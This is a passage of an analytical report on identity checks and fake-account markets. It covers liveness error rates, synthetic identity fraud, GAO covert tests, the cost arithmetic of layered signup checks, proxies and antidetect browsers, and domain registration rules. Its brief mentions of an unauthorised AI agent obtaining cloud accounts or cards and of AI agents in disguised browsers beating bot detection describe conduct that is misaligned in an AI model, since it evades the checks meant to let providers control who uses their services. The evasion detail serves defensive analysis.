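|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Seven of the nine products kept false rejections below 3% in office light with staff helping, but only four did when people took their own selfies, and only product G did in near darkness. Product C would have looked perfect in an ordinary laboratory test, but in the dark it rejected 66% of faces photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those taken with a Samsung Galaxy S22. Howard and colleagues warn that a company with many complaints may loosen the settings, which would let more attacks through in any light.

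An honest applicant has to pass every step of an identity check, so the errors at each step add up. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarises a DHS analysis of 3,024 combinations of document, face-matching and liveness products. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. If the errors at each step are independent, three steps that each accept 77% of honest people would together accept about 46%.

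SAIC, a US government contractor whose scientists run these tests, also sells testing to companies, so it has a reason to emphasise how badly an untested combination can perform. A sensible buyer would not choose the three products at random. By the vendors' figures from the 2025 round, a service combining Microblink's document inspection with Paravision's face matching and liveness check would reject fewer than 4% of honest applicants. The rate would be higher for people who take the pictures at home in poor light, but the gap between 4% and 54% shows how much the rejection rate depends on the choice of products.

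### When stored documents leak

A check can also harm people who pass it. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed a breach at an outside customer support company and said hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The users had sent in the photos to appeal decisions about their age. They could not know how well the support company protected its files or how long it would keep them.

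Customers can change a leaked password in a minute, but replacing a passport takes weeks and costs money, and they can't replace their faces. Thieves can also use leaked pictures of identity documents to pass checks at other companies, because the pictures show genuine documents with the correct security features and real people's names. If the thieves also have a selfie, they can use it to create a fake video of the owner.

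Deleting the pictures soon after the check would prevent most of this harm. In the General Services Administration study, vendors had to delete all data within 24 hours of each check, so their products can evidently work without a permanent archive. But a service that deletes everything can't compare new faces with those of earlier customers or give investigators a copy of the document, and KYC rules may require a bank to keep some records for years. Reading the passport's chip would also help, because a leaked photo of the passport doesn't include the chip's signed data.

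## Can an invented person pass a check against official records?

Many companies check a new customer by comparing a name, date of birth, address and perhaps an identity number with a database, without asking for a document or a photo. An invented person can pass if the database already contains the invented details. If it doesn't, the company has to decide what to do with an applicant whose details don't match, and US government tests found serious weaknesses in how these cases were handled. The testers have described four of their invented applicants in detail, and all four got what they applied for despite setting off an automatic warning.

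### A new person made from old details

Lenders used to define synthetic identity fraud in several ways, which made their figures hard to compare. In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, brought together 12 fraud experts to agree on a definition, according to its *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*. They defined it as the use of a combination of personal details "to fabricate a person or entity in order to commit a dishonest act" that benefits the fraudster. The Federal Reserve published the definition in April 2021 and repeats it in its *Toolkit Module 1*.

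A synthetic identity describes a person who doesn't exist, whereas in ordinary identity theft the fraudster impersonates a real person, who will probably notice the strange charges. To create a synthetic identity, a fraudster might combine a child's Social Security number, which the US government issues to track earnings and benefits, with a different name and an adult's date of birth. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) also counts identities made by slightly altering real details, and identities with no real details at all.

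A synthetic identity is an invented person, who may exist only as entries in databases. It differs from a forged document, which can carry a real person's name, although the fraudster may need a forged driving licence if someone asks to see one.

### How a database comes to confirm an invention

US banks often use data from other companies to meet their know your customer (KYC) duties. Credit bureaus, which record how people borrow and repay, sell checks of an applicant's details against their own files. GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024) notes that some details in these files come from utility companies and others from people's earlier applications for jobs or credit. If a fraudster wrote the earlier application, the bank is comparing the fraudster's new claim with their own earlier one, and the two will agree whether or not the person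 exists.

Even a failed credit application can help create a record of an invented person. When a lender asks a credit bureau about someone new, the bureau opens a file, which remains even if the lender refuses the loan. Other lenders may then treat the file as evidence that the person exists. Once one of them approves some credit, the fraudster can repay on time for months or years, then borrow as much as possible and disappear.

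An invented identity may also harm the real owner of the Social Security number it uses. According to the Federal Reserve, credit bureaus assume that the first person to apply for credit with a number is its rightful owner. Anyone who uses it later has to prove who they are, so a child whose number a fraudster has used may grow up to find that lenders trust the invented person more.

Banks can look for details that don't fit together, such as a 40-year-old whose credit history began six months ago. But the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) warns that immigrants and people who have recently left prison or poverty can show the same pattern. A bank that rejected everyone with a short credit history would stop some invented people but also turn away many real applicants.

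### Why nobody complains

Fraudsters tend to choose numbers belonging to children, elderly people or homeless people, who seldom check their credit records. If the government never issued the number, it has no owner to complain. The lender knows it has lost money but can't find the borrower, and often records the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

Mistaking the fraud for ordinary bad debt hides it from the statistics and can also help the fraudster. Credit bureaus delete an ordinary bad debt after seven years, and the Federal Reserve notes that the fraudster can then try to use the same identity again.

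### Twenty applicants who didn't exist

Covert tests avoid this counting problem because the investigators know every applicant is invented. GAO invented 20 people for its tests of the federal health insurance marketplace. Four of them got coverage for the last two months of 2024, and GAO then sought coverage for all 20 for 2025. The marketplace approved 19, and GAO dropped the other application when a broker stopped replying. The marketplace later cancelled one person's coverage because GAO hadn't sent proof of citizenship. In September 2025, the government was paying insurers more than $10,000 a month in subsidies for the remaining 18.

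The table shows what happened to the four people who applied in 2024.

| Route | Proof of identity | Other proof the marketplace wanted | What GAO sent in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Forged documents | Income, citizenship | Nothing |
| Website | Forged documents | None | – |
| Broker listed on the official website | None | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Forged proof of citizenship |
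| Broker found through an advertisement | None | Social Security number, income, citizenship | Nothing |

The automatic checks worked better than these results suggest. The website asks questions based on the applicant's credit report, and the invented people didn't have one. Both website applicants failed, as GAO had expected, but the marketplace accepted forged identity documents instead. For the other two applicants, the brokers' software flagged the Social Security numbers, which the government had never issued. The brokers phoned the marketplace's call centre and, with its help, submitted the applications anyway. In one case the marketplace said that documents had confirmed the applicant's income, although GAO hadn't sent any.

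A service needs an alternative for people who fail an automatic check, because a real person, such as a recent immigrant, may also lack a credit report. But if the alternative is easier to pass, a fraudster loses nothing by failing the first check. GAO's invented applicants were also fairly crude. Someone who had spent a year building a credit record for an invented person might have answered the website's questions correctly and not needed the forged documents.

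Late applications partly explain the 2024 results, because the deadlines for sending the missing documents all fell after the applicants' coverage had ended. That can't explain why 18 applicants still had coverage the following September, but GAO left the details of the 2025 applications for a later report. In July 2026, GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) still described the investigation as ongoing.

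The marketplace's data suggest that the problem extends beyond the tests. In 2023, one Social Security number appeared on more than 125 insurance policies, totalling over 71 years of coverage. Officials told GAO that the marketplace lets people enrol with a number already in use so that the real owner can still enrol if a thief used it first. This is fairer to the owner than the credit bureaus' rule, but it also lets a fraudster reuse a number.

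GAO also found more than 19,000 Social Security numbers that belonged to people listed as dead but that the marketplace had recorded under different names and dates of birth. Some of these may be synthetic identities, though a mistyped digit could produce the same mismatch.

Removing doubtful customers after they sign up also causes problems. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans*, reports that the Trump administration removed about 760,000 people from marketplace plans to fight fraud and later reinstated some of them. The administration has released few details of how it chose whom to remove, so we can't tell from the total how many were invented or how many were real people who lost their insurance by mistake.

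GAO has recommended stronger proof that customers consent to what brokers do in their names, such as the one-time codes some state marketplaces use. These codes should protect real people from dishonest brokers, but they would do less against a broker who invents a customer to earn a commission, because the broker can also supply the phone number.

### Where the loss figures come from

Discussions of synthetic identities often repeat two claims: that these identities cost US lenders $6 billion in a year, and that fraud models miss 85% to 95% of them. The Federal Reserve's papers include both figures, but neither is the Federal Reserve's own finding.

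Auriemma Group, a consultancy, estimated that synthetic identities cost lenders $6 billion in 2016, or 20% of their credit losses, at an average of $15,000 per identity. These figures imply that about 400,000 invented borrowers defaulted that year. By comparison, financial institutions reported about 3,000 suspicious cases to the US Treasury in 2021, worth $182 million. GAO thinks the Treasury figure is probably too low, because lenders mistake many cases for bad debts. That is a good reason to expect a higher total, but it doesn't justify one 33 times as high. Nobody can count invented borrowers whom lenders haven't recognised, so an estimate like Auriemma's depends on assumptions about which bad debts were fraud.

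GAO also mentions a loss of $20 billion in 2020, a figure from a Federal Reserve publication that cited another study. GAO doesn't name that study, so the figure is best ignored. McKinsey, another consultancy, claims that synthetic identity fraud is America's fastest-growing financial crime, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure its growth when lenders so often fail to recognise it.

The figure of 85% to 95% comes from ID Analytics, a company that sold fraud detection. It identified applicants it thought were synthetic, then found that other fraud models hadn't flagged most of them. According to the Federal Reserve, those models were designed to catch ordinary identity theft, so it isn't surprising that they missed synthetic identities. The result also depends on whether ID Analytics identified synthetic applicants correctly. If some of them were real immigrants with short credit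 histories, not flagging them was correct.

A figure from TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud detection, has the same weakness. TransUnion found that lenders wrote off fewer than 30% of accounts that probably belonged to synthetic identities. The Federal Reserve takes this to mean that the rest were behaving like normal customers for the time being, but some may have belonged to real people whom TransUnion had misclassified.

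### Asking the office that issued the number

A bank can check an applicant's details with the US Social Security Administration, which issues Social Security numbers, instead of relying on old loan applications. The agency launched an electronic service for this in June 2020. The bank sends a name, a Social Security number and a date of birth, and learns whether all three match the agency's records and whether those records list the person as dead. A fraudster can't add an invented person to these records just by applying for a credit card. If the fraudster attaches a false name to a child's number, the details won't match.

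However, a fraudster who has all three of a real person's details will pass, and the agency tells users that a match doesn't prove identity. The Federal Reserve quotes 2019 prices from the credit bureau Experian of $1 for a stolen Social Security number and $30 for a full set of one person's details, so forcing fraudsters to use a full set adds little to their costs. The requirement may still help, because the person whose details were stolen might notice the fraud, and comparing the applicant's face with that person's genuine document might expose it.

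Banks have used the service much less than the agency expected. It had forecast 1.1 billion checks in the 2021 financial year, from 123 directly connected organisations. By 2023, the service was handling 76.8 million checks a year, 7% of the forecast. They came from 25 organisations, though these included intermediaries acting for about 946 financial institutions. One reason was the price, which rose from $276,500 in 2019 to $4.5 million in 2023 for a company making seven million checks a year.

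The agency has since made the service cheaper and more informative. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that fees fell by about 25%. The Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* lists prices that work out to 51 cents per check for the smallest users and about three cents for the largest, if they use their whole allowance.

Banks had also complained that they couldn't tell whether a mismatch meant fraud, a typing error or a change of surname. In 2024, the agency's officials opposed giving more detailed results, partly because fraudsters might use them to correct invented identities. The service now shows banks which detail didn't match. This should help honest customers with a mistyped birthday, but banks will need to be careful about what they tell applicants.

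It is not known whether the service has reduced fraud. When GAO reviewed it in 2024, the agency running it had no measure of its effect on synthetic identities and was focused on recovering its costs.

Some countries rely less on identity numbers that anyone can copy. An Estonian identity card, for example, contains a chip with a secret key, which the holder unlocks with a PIN. When the holder uses the card online, the service receives their state-registered name and proof that the card is present. Someone who pairs an invented name with a real number has no card, and would have to deceive the issuing office to get one. But people can still lend their cards and PINs, and a service with foreign customers needs another check for anyone without a card.

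The Federal Reserve says synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere because American companies depend on fixed details such as Social Security numbers. The explanation is plausible, but reliable counts for other countries are hard to find, and the American estimates are too weak to support a comparison.

### What carries over to a cloud account

Cloud providers seldom check credit records, so someone who invents a customer to open a cloud account doesn't need to spend years repaying loans. The invented person mainly needs a working phone number and a card. The loss estimates and the figure of 85% to 95% concern lending, so we can infer little from them about cloud signups. Cloud providers can't use the Social Security service for their own signups, because the law limits that service to financial institutions and companies working for them.

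An invented person with a good credit record could still help someone open a cloud account, because a bank may issue that person a genuine card. The address would match the bank's records, and there would be no real cardholder to notice the charge and dispute it, as the owner of a stolen card might. The cloud provider probably wouldn't mind, since the bank would bear any loss, but it would have only a fictitious name if it wanted to know who was responsible for the account. An unauthorised AI agent could also use such a card, although the agent or an accomplice would first have to deceive a bank.

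Business accounts can have the same problem. The Federal Reserve's definition of synthetic identity fraud covers invented organisations as well as people, and fraudsters also use synthetic identities to set up fake businesses. A cloud provider that looks up a new business customer in a commercial directory learns little if the business wrote its own entry.

GAO's findings about failed checks apply most directly to cloud providers, which also have to deal with honest people their software has refused and may ask them to send a document or contact support. GAO needed only four invented people to find that forged documents or a phone call could overcome a correct warning. A provider could test its own process with a few invented customers.

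## How much do several checks together add?

Few services rely on a single check, and signing up with AWS can involve four. Each extra check makes a fake account more expensive, but the hardest check usually accounts for most of the increase, and a fraudster who looks like an ordinary customer may never face it. In late 2025, fake accounts on seven social networks sold for between 0.8 and 72 euro cents. On some of those networks, removing fake accounts after signup probably raised the real price of a fake account more than any signup check did.

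### Working out the price

Suppose a signup has three checks, and a fraudster who fails any of them has to start again. Let c₁ be the cost of one attempt at the first check and p₁ its pass rate, and so on for the others. Every attempt costs c₁, but the fraudster pays c₂ only after passing the first check, and c₃ only after passing the first two. Only a share p₁p₂p₃ of attempts gets through all three, so the price of a usable account is:

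(c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃) ÷ (p₁p₂p₃)

In an invented example, a CAPTCHA answer costs one cent and works 60% of the time. A phone code costs 26 cents, the average price for an American number, and works 80% of the time. A forged document costs $3 and works half the time.

| Checks | Price of a usable account | Price of 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | $0.02 | $167 |
| CAPTCHA and phone code | $0.35 | $3,460 |
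| CAPTCHA, phone code and document | $6.69 | $66,900 |

The forged document accounts for nearly all of the final price. For each success, the fraudster needs two forgeries, which cost $6, and has to pass the CAPTCHA and phone code twice, which costs another 69 cents. Making the CAPTCHA so hard that only 30% of attempts succeed would add just four cents, and it would make signup harder for honest customers too.

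Prices from 2014 follow the same pattern. Thomas and colleagues found CAPTCHA answers from human solvers selling for 70 cents per thousand, and 15,000 to 30,000 network addresses for $250 a month. If a seller opened ten accounts from each address, the CAPTCHA answer, mailbox and network address would together have cost about a cent per account. Google accounts with a verified phone number sold for 9 to 50 cents.

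The order of the checks matters too. If the service in the example asked for the document first, the fraudster would waste good forgeries on attempts that later failed at the CAPTCHA or phone code, and the price would rise to $12.85. But the service would have to inspect a document from everyone who started to sign up, and many honest people would probably leave if they had to show a passport on the first page.

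A small fee is simpler. In October 2023, X began testing a $1 annual charge, along with phone verification, for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines. A $1 charge at the end of the example's two-check signup would raise the price from 35 cents to $1.35. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) notes that X had not published any results and that fees exclude people in poorer communities.

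Whether a cost of $6.69 per account deters abuse depends on what an account is worth to the abuser. That cost would make cryptocurrency mining unprofitable, but a reseller of free cloud credit might still profit. A person or AI agent that needs only one account can get it for less than $7.

### When one success pays for many accounts

The formula assumes that the checks are independent and that every attempt starts afresh. One good false identity can break both assumptions.

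Suppose that half of all forgeries always pass the document check and the other half never do. The fraudster needs about two tries to find one that passes, and can then reuse it. If the service doesn't detect the reuse, the document check adds about $6 to the total cost of all ten thousand accounts, instead of more than $6 to each. If the service allows ten accounts per document, the total rises to about $9,800. It reaches $66,900 only if the service accepts each document once. In this example, tracking document reuse protects the service far more than inspecting documents does.

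The same strength can also get a false identity through several checks. An invented person with a credit record, for example, may have both a genuine bank card and a phone contract. Two checks that each stop half of all false identities will together stop three quarters if they work independently, but only half if they stop the same ones. Google had this problem when abusers could get phone numbers by solving a CAPTCHA.

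Honest customers who fail one check are also more likely to fail others. Someone who has just moved to a new country, for example, may have no local phone number, bank card or credit file. Several checks together therefore turn away fewer honest customers than they would if the failures were independent, but the same people keep getting turned away.

### Signals the applicant doesn't see

Many services use hidden scoring beyond CAPTCHAs. They check whether the applicant's network address belongs to a home or a data centre, and they record how quickly the applicant fills in the form. They also build a "fingerprint" of the device from details such as its screen and graphics chip, and look for links to earlier accounts, such as a shared payment card. The service combines these signals into a risk score, then accepts the applicant, refuses them, or asks for another check.

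Risk scores spare most honest customers the more demanding checks, but fraudsters who keep their scores low can avoid those checks too. GitLab, for instance, asks only high-risk users for a card. If the service in the earlier example asked only suspicious applicants for a document, and a fraudster could always keep a low score by spending ten cents per attempt on a disguise, a usable account would cost about 55 cents instead of $6.69.

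*Exploring the Insecurity of Google Account Registration Protocol via Model Checking*, a 2019 paper by Xie, Wang and colleagues, gives a detailed outside account of such a system. It found that Google let one device open three accounts a day before asking for a phone number. Each number could then verify at most two accounts a day and ten in total. Google also checked whether the mouse pointer was over the button when a click arrived. The researchers changed a test computer's network connection, software and hardware one at a time, and Google still recognised it. They eventually disguised the computer, but considered the cost large for anyone opening accounts in bulk.

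Phone-verified Google accounts were selling for up to $4.50 each by then, nine times the highest price that Thomas and colleagues had found five years earlier. Google's hidden checks may explain part of the increase, but Google had also become stricter about phone numbers, and accounts with American numbers cost eight times as much as others. Even so, the researchers found gaps that let them create phone-verified accounts for as little as half the market price. For example, different Google services didn't share their lists of blocked phone numbers. The researchers reported the gaps to Google.

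### Borrowed addresses and disguised browsers

Fraudsters can hide their network address with a residential proxy, a service that sends their traffic through somebody's home internet connection, so that the website sees an ordinary household. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, reports an estimate by the Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, and says that many of the owners may not know their connections are used this way. Some of them bought a cheap television box that relays other people's traffic. Krebs (2026), in *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm*, describes software that has made millions of such boxes do this over the past four years.

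Companies have had some success against these networks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) reports that in January Google took down a Chinese company's proxy network, which affected millions of devices. There seem to be no published figures on whether proxies became more expensive afterwards. Blocking the addresses is also unfair to the households, who may be unable to open an account because a TV box in their home is part of a proxy network.

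A fraudster with enough IP addresses can make per-address limits almost useless. Prosopo's *Faking browsers is easy — but not at scale* describes an attack on one customer that sent nearly 1.5 million requests in 30 days from 131,819 home IP addresses. That is about 11 requests per address, which wouldn't look odd from a family. The requests stood out because they appeared to come from Chrome on Windows, while the customer's service works only through phone apps. Prosopo, which sells bot protection, concludes that home addresses are now cheap to rent, but that it isn't cheap to get thousands of browsers that really differ from each other. The attackers were trying to get into existing accounts, but someone opening new ones would need the same equipment.

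Antidetect browsers are meant to solve this problem by showing websites a different false fingerprint for each account. Check Point Research reported in October 2026 that these browsers let a single operator quietly manage many identities. Fraudsters can also rent real phones. According to the security company Group-IB, an industry that rents out remotely controlled phones emerged between 2020 and 2023, using the same kind of device farms that fraudsters were building. These phones have real fingerprints, so online services have to look for other signs, such as many accounts behaving alike.

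Disguising a browser can also make it easier to detect. Castle's *330 custom email domains* describes a campaign that tried to register tens of thousands of accounts with a modified version of Chrome. The browser randomised how it drew images so that each copy would look different, but the results were unlike those of any normal browser. The mouse movements and graphics chip details didn't match a normal browser's either. Castle says it blocked the campaign, but it sells this kind of detection and can't report on campaigns it missed.

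Bot checks look less effective in tests from the attacker's side. CISO Platform's *cside Research Reveals AI Agent Attackers Use Stealth Browsers* reports that AI agents in disguised browsers got past two large bot-detection products in 81 of 100 attempts. The company behind the test, cside, sells a competing approach. The same article cites a 2025 academic study in which disguised bots got past commercial products about 53% of the time. If each attempt were independent, adding a hidden check that bots pass 53% of the time would nearly double the price of an account, while one they pass 81% of the time would raise it by less than a quarter.

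Services can't simply refuse everyone whose browser looks unusual. MarTech Series reports that Fingerprint, which sells device identification, found signs of tampering in 4.4% of desktop browser identifications in 2025, nearly twice the 2024 share. Some of those browsers may belong to people who only wanted more privacy. Fingerprint says that legitimate visitors' growing use of VPNs makes them harder to distinguish from malicious ones.

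### What happens when researchers try to get in

Tests of real signup pages cover the visible and hidden checks together. The most useful recent one is reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia. Between September and November 2025, the researchers tried to open accounts automatically on seven social networks, compared the prices of fake accounts in three markets, and bought fake likes, comments and followers. Five weeks later, they checked how many of the 30,011 accounts that supplied the fake engagement still existed.

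The last column below divides each price by the share of accounts that survived. It is only a rough guide, because the team compared prices for different accounts from the ones that delivered the fake activity.

| Platform | Automated signup | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | Not achieved | 71.5 | 96% | About €18 |
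| Bluesky | Suspended at once | 11.6 | 55% | 26 cents |
| Facebook | Suspended at once | 8.6 | 39% | 14 cents |
| TikTok | Worked | 7.2 | 4% | 8 cents |
| YouTube | Worked | 6.7 | 55% | 15 cents |
| X | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA | 1.3 | 82% | 7 cents |
| Instagram | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA | 0.8 | 22% | 1 cent |

CAPTCHAs don't seem to have raised prices much. X and Instagram accounts were the cheapest, though both platforms usually required a CAPTCHA, which the researchers often sent to a solving service. Accounts cost slightly more on Facebook and Bluesky, which suspended the automated accounts immediately. This is consistent with hidden checks adding a few cents to the price of an account, but the evidence is weak because it covers only seven platforms, which differ in many other ways.

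Instagram accounts also cost far less than the ten US cents that code sellers charge on average for an Instagram phone code. Account sellers must therefore have had a cheaper way to get accounts, perhaps by signing up with only an email address or using one number for many accounts. The price of passing a check is a poor guide to the price of an account if people can avoid the check.

Checks that detect automation can miss fake accounts opened by hand. Bluesky suspended the accounts opened by software, but the researchers had no trouble opening fake ones there manually. Facebook blocked some manually opened accounts too, yet the team still ended up with four on every platform. VKontakte, a Russian social network, accepts registrations only through its phone app, which would have required more complicated automation than the team attempted. Its result therefore shows little about how well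 its checks would resist a determined attacker.

In an earlier test, in 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame got bots to post on all eight platforms they tried, including LinkedIn, Reddit and Mastodon. This is weaker evidence about signup than it first appears, because the researchers opened the accounts by hand and used software only to log in and post. The posts also contained little more than the word "test", so moderators had almost nothing to notice.

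The Notre Dame results show how attackers learn from failure. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before the fourth worked. Under the formula's assumptions, a pass rate of one in four would make each working account four times as expensive. But the researchers suspected that logging in too often had caused the suspensions, and an attacker who learned to avoid that might succeed far more often. They estimated that an attacker could open about a hundred accounts by hand in a few hours.

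### What company counts leave out

Companies' own figures, such as the 3.3 million signups Stripe's tool blocked in a month, are much larger than any experiment's, but they leave out the fraud that got through. The NATO team could calculate a removal rate because it had a list of fake accounts to check, which a company counting its own blocks doesn't have.

Published counts are also hard to compare. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Meta reports how many fake accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram. YouTube and Bluesky publish only partial annual figures, and X's latest report covered 2024. TikTok publishes the most detail and was the only company that agreed to discuss the experiment, yet it removed only 4% of the fake accounts, while X removed 82%. A company's openness about enforcement therefore seems a poor guide to how much it enforces.

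Security companies' percentages can also be misleading because they may cover something other than confirmed fake signups. Pogorelec reports that Akamai, which protects websites, classed 26.6% of login attempts in a 30-day sample from July and August 2026 as high or critical risk. These were attempts to enter existing accounts, and Akamai had flagged them for investigation without confirming fraud.

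Social networks may also have a reason not to search thoroughly for fake accounts. Radivojevic and colleagues point out that more users can bring in more advertising money. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* argues that US regulators could treat it as fraud if a company boasted to investors about growth from automated signups.

### Buying an account that already exists

Many people who use fake accounts buy them from sellers, who open the accounts, get them through the signup checks and hand over the passwords. *Inside the Account Fraud Economy*, from the retail and hotel security group RH-ISAC, describes getting past verification as "a service with a catalog and a price list". Okta found dozens of online shops, built from the same templates, that sold account-related products alongside proxies and phone farms.

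A check may stop 99% of the people who try to get past it, but if one competent seller can pass it cheaply and in bulk, everyone else can buy accounts from that seller. The price then depends on that seller's costs and on how much competition there is.

Buyers can also get accounts with privileges that a new customer would have to wait or apply for. The NATO researchers bought accounts ready to run advertisements on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. These cost more than ordinary accounts, especially on YouTube, but for €130 the researchers' campaigns got 206,234 views. They couldn't find such accounts for X, so they bought an ordinary one and set up the advertising themselves. They left VKontakte out of the advertising test because it requires a complex identity check linked to the government.

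Some businesses in this trade seem to be small. Latvia's financial intelligence unit traced some of the researchers' payments for fake engagement and estimated that one Russia-based provider had received about $265,000 in two years. The provider may have had other income, since the unit could trace only four of the ten payments all the way. But if the estimate is roughly right, adding even a few cents to the cost of each account could matter to a business of that size.

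### What a service can see later

A service has to guess at signup what an applicant will do, but it can monitor the account's behavior afterward. A cloud provider can notice that an account has started mining cryptocurrency, and a social network can notice that hundreds of accounts like the same posts within minutes. It can also notice when an account suddenly moves to a different device and country, which may mean somebody has sold it. Cloudflare now offers websites a scrambled identifier for each user, so they can connect actions that look harmless individually.

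Monitoring raises the price of an account in the same way as another check. If a service removes half of all fake accounts before they are useful, a fraudster has to buy twice as many. Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the accounts that Thomas and colleagues had bought, so each account that lasted had cost about three times its advertised price. On VKontakte, a removal rate of 96% would multiply the price by 25. This multiplier is very sensitive to small changes in the removal rate, and at 92% it would be only 12.5.

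Platforms seem to be getting better at removing fake accounts. The seven networks in the NATO test removed an average of 50.4% of them within five weeks in 2025, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. The 2025 average includes Bluesky for the first time, but leaving it out barely changes the figure. The researchers didn't measure how many honest users the platforms removed by mistake, so VKontakte might have caught nearly every fake account by also deleting many real ones.

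Removing fake accounts can come too late to undo the harm. VKontakte deleted almost all of the fake accounts, but about 70% of the fake activity was still visible after four weeks. An abuser can do damage with a cloud account within hours, so low spending limits in the account's first weeks may protect the provider better than a quick ban.

Fraudsters can also wait. RH-ISAC describes how they build up an ordinary transaction history on an account before exploiting it, much as they do with invented borrowers. A service that watches new customers most closely may be paying less attention by the time these accounts become useful. But waiting ties up the seller's money, and every extra week gives the service another chance to link the account to one it has already banned.

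Reports from other users don't reliably remove the fake accounts that signup checks miss. When the NATO researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok deleted the fake activity on posts that the team showed it, but left similar activity on the team's other posts.

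## What happened when companies were required to identify their customers?

A company that tightens its own signup checks may only send fraudsters to a competitor. Governments can try to prevent this by requiring a whole industry to identify its customers, but the results so far are mixed. A Chinese rule drove spammers away from Chinese web addresses, but they moved to Russian ones and sent as much spam as before. Danish identity checks removed nearly all suspected scam shops from Danish addresses, though nobody seems to have counted how many reopened elsewhere. Many companies ignore such rules. When researchers asked firms around the world to set up an anonymous company for them, 22% of the replies included no request for identification.

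### Spam moves from China to Russia

The closest precedent for cloud accounts is the domain name, such as example.com. Spammers and fake shops need domain names so that victims can reach their websites, and they keep needing new ones because security companies block the old ones. Customers buy names from companies called registrars. A single registry manages all names with the same ending, such as .cn for China or .dk for Denmark, and sets rules for every registrar that sells them.

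For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain name cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and buyers had to provide few documents. By 2009, .cn names accounted for 30% to 50% of spam containing web links, according to Symantec figures in eWeek's *Spammers May Be Hoping for Looser China Net Policies*. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus (2009) reported that many networks outside China had started blocking emails that linked to .cn names.

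On 14 December 2009, the Chinese registry began to require formal paper documents. Krebs on Security reported that applicants needed a business licence and an identity card, and that individuals could no longer register domain names. Orrick's *China Strengthening Domain Name Registration* (2010) links the rule, which also targeted spam, to a government campaign against "lewd, obscene and violent content".

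In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the domain names that appeared in three collections of spam and on a blacklist for about four months around the change. They also looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000 of these names. Within days of the change, spammers had almost stopped registering new .cn names. They bought Russian .ru names instead, and from mid-January they were registering about as many of these as they had previously registered .cn names. The total volume of spam didn't change. Spammers also kept using their stockpiled .cn names, which still worked, for another six weeks.

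The study can't show that the paperwork drove the spammers out, because the lowest reported price of a .cn name rose to about $10 at around the same time. Someone who buys hundreds of names a day might well leave over the price alone. Much of the fall also came before the registry announced the rule, which Liu and colleagues suggest may mean that some spammers had inside information. But it is hard to doubt that spammers moved to .ru, since few had used .ru names before they abandoned .cn.

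Russia then planned a similar rule, which would require applicants for .ru names to provide a copy of a passport or company registration papers from 1 April 2010. One researcher told Krebs on Security (2010) that he looked forward to another exodus, but it doesn't seem to have happened. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reports that .ru names later made up a third of the different domain names that the security company M86 saw in spam in August. It isn't clear how carefully anyone checked the passport copies.

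The Chinese rule also blocked honest people, since it stopped all individuals from registering domain names. In Fox Business' *Spam-linked Chinese domain registrar caught in porn cleanup*, Zhao Wei, the head of a Beijing security company, called this "just a temporary solution" because keeping it would limit the growth of the internet.

### Denmark's scam shops

Denmark's registry had a narrower problem with online shops that used .dk names to sell counterfeit goods or collect card details. *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*, published by DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk, reports that an analysis in November 2017 found 3,075 suspected scam shops, 6.73% of all active shops with .dk names.

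That month the registry began to check identities more strictly, as Danish law requires. Danes now have to use their national electronic login, and the registry looks them up in the state's population or company register. The registry scores foreign applicants for risk. According to DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018), a low-risk applicant can use the domain name immediately but has 30 days to send identity documents, while a high-risk applicant has to send them before the name will work. The registry also checked existing customers and deleted the domain names of those who didn't provide valid documents.

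By the end of March 2018, the number of suspected scam shops had fallen to 475. The registry then tightened its checks on foreigners again, and DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that about 50 were left, or 0.12% of Danish shops.

DIFO commissioned these counts itself, and they compare .dk only with its own past. Danish courts were also ordering the seizure of scam shops' names during this period. The shops may also have had very few owners. Securing Industry reports that the EU's intellectual property office studied similar shops in Sweden, Germany, Britain and Spain, and concluded that thousands of them probably belonged to one or a few businesses. One such business could have caused much of the fall by choosing to leave Denmark. Even so, the checks are the most likely cause, because by June 2018 the registry had removed 3,816 names for lack of identity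 documents.

The number of removed names exceeds the fall in suspected scam shops by about 800. Some of these extra names may have belonged to fraudsters whom the analysis missed or who had not yet opened a shop. Others may have belonged to honest foreigners who overlooked an email or had no acceptable document, but DIFO does not estimate how many.

It is also unclear how many of the scam shops moved. The current registry, Punktum dk, reports that Danish internet companies are under court orders to block 3,578 domain names, of which 1,009 end in .com and only seven in .dk. Most of the orders concern intellectual property or gambling, and the figures don't show how many of the sites are fake shops, so they are not clear evidence of displacement. Danish authorities can also ask the registry to suspend a .dk name, so they have less need to block one.

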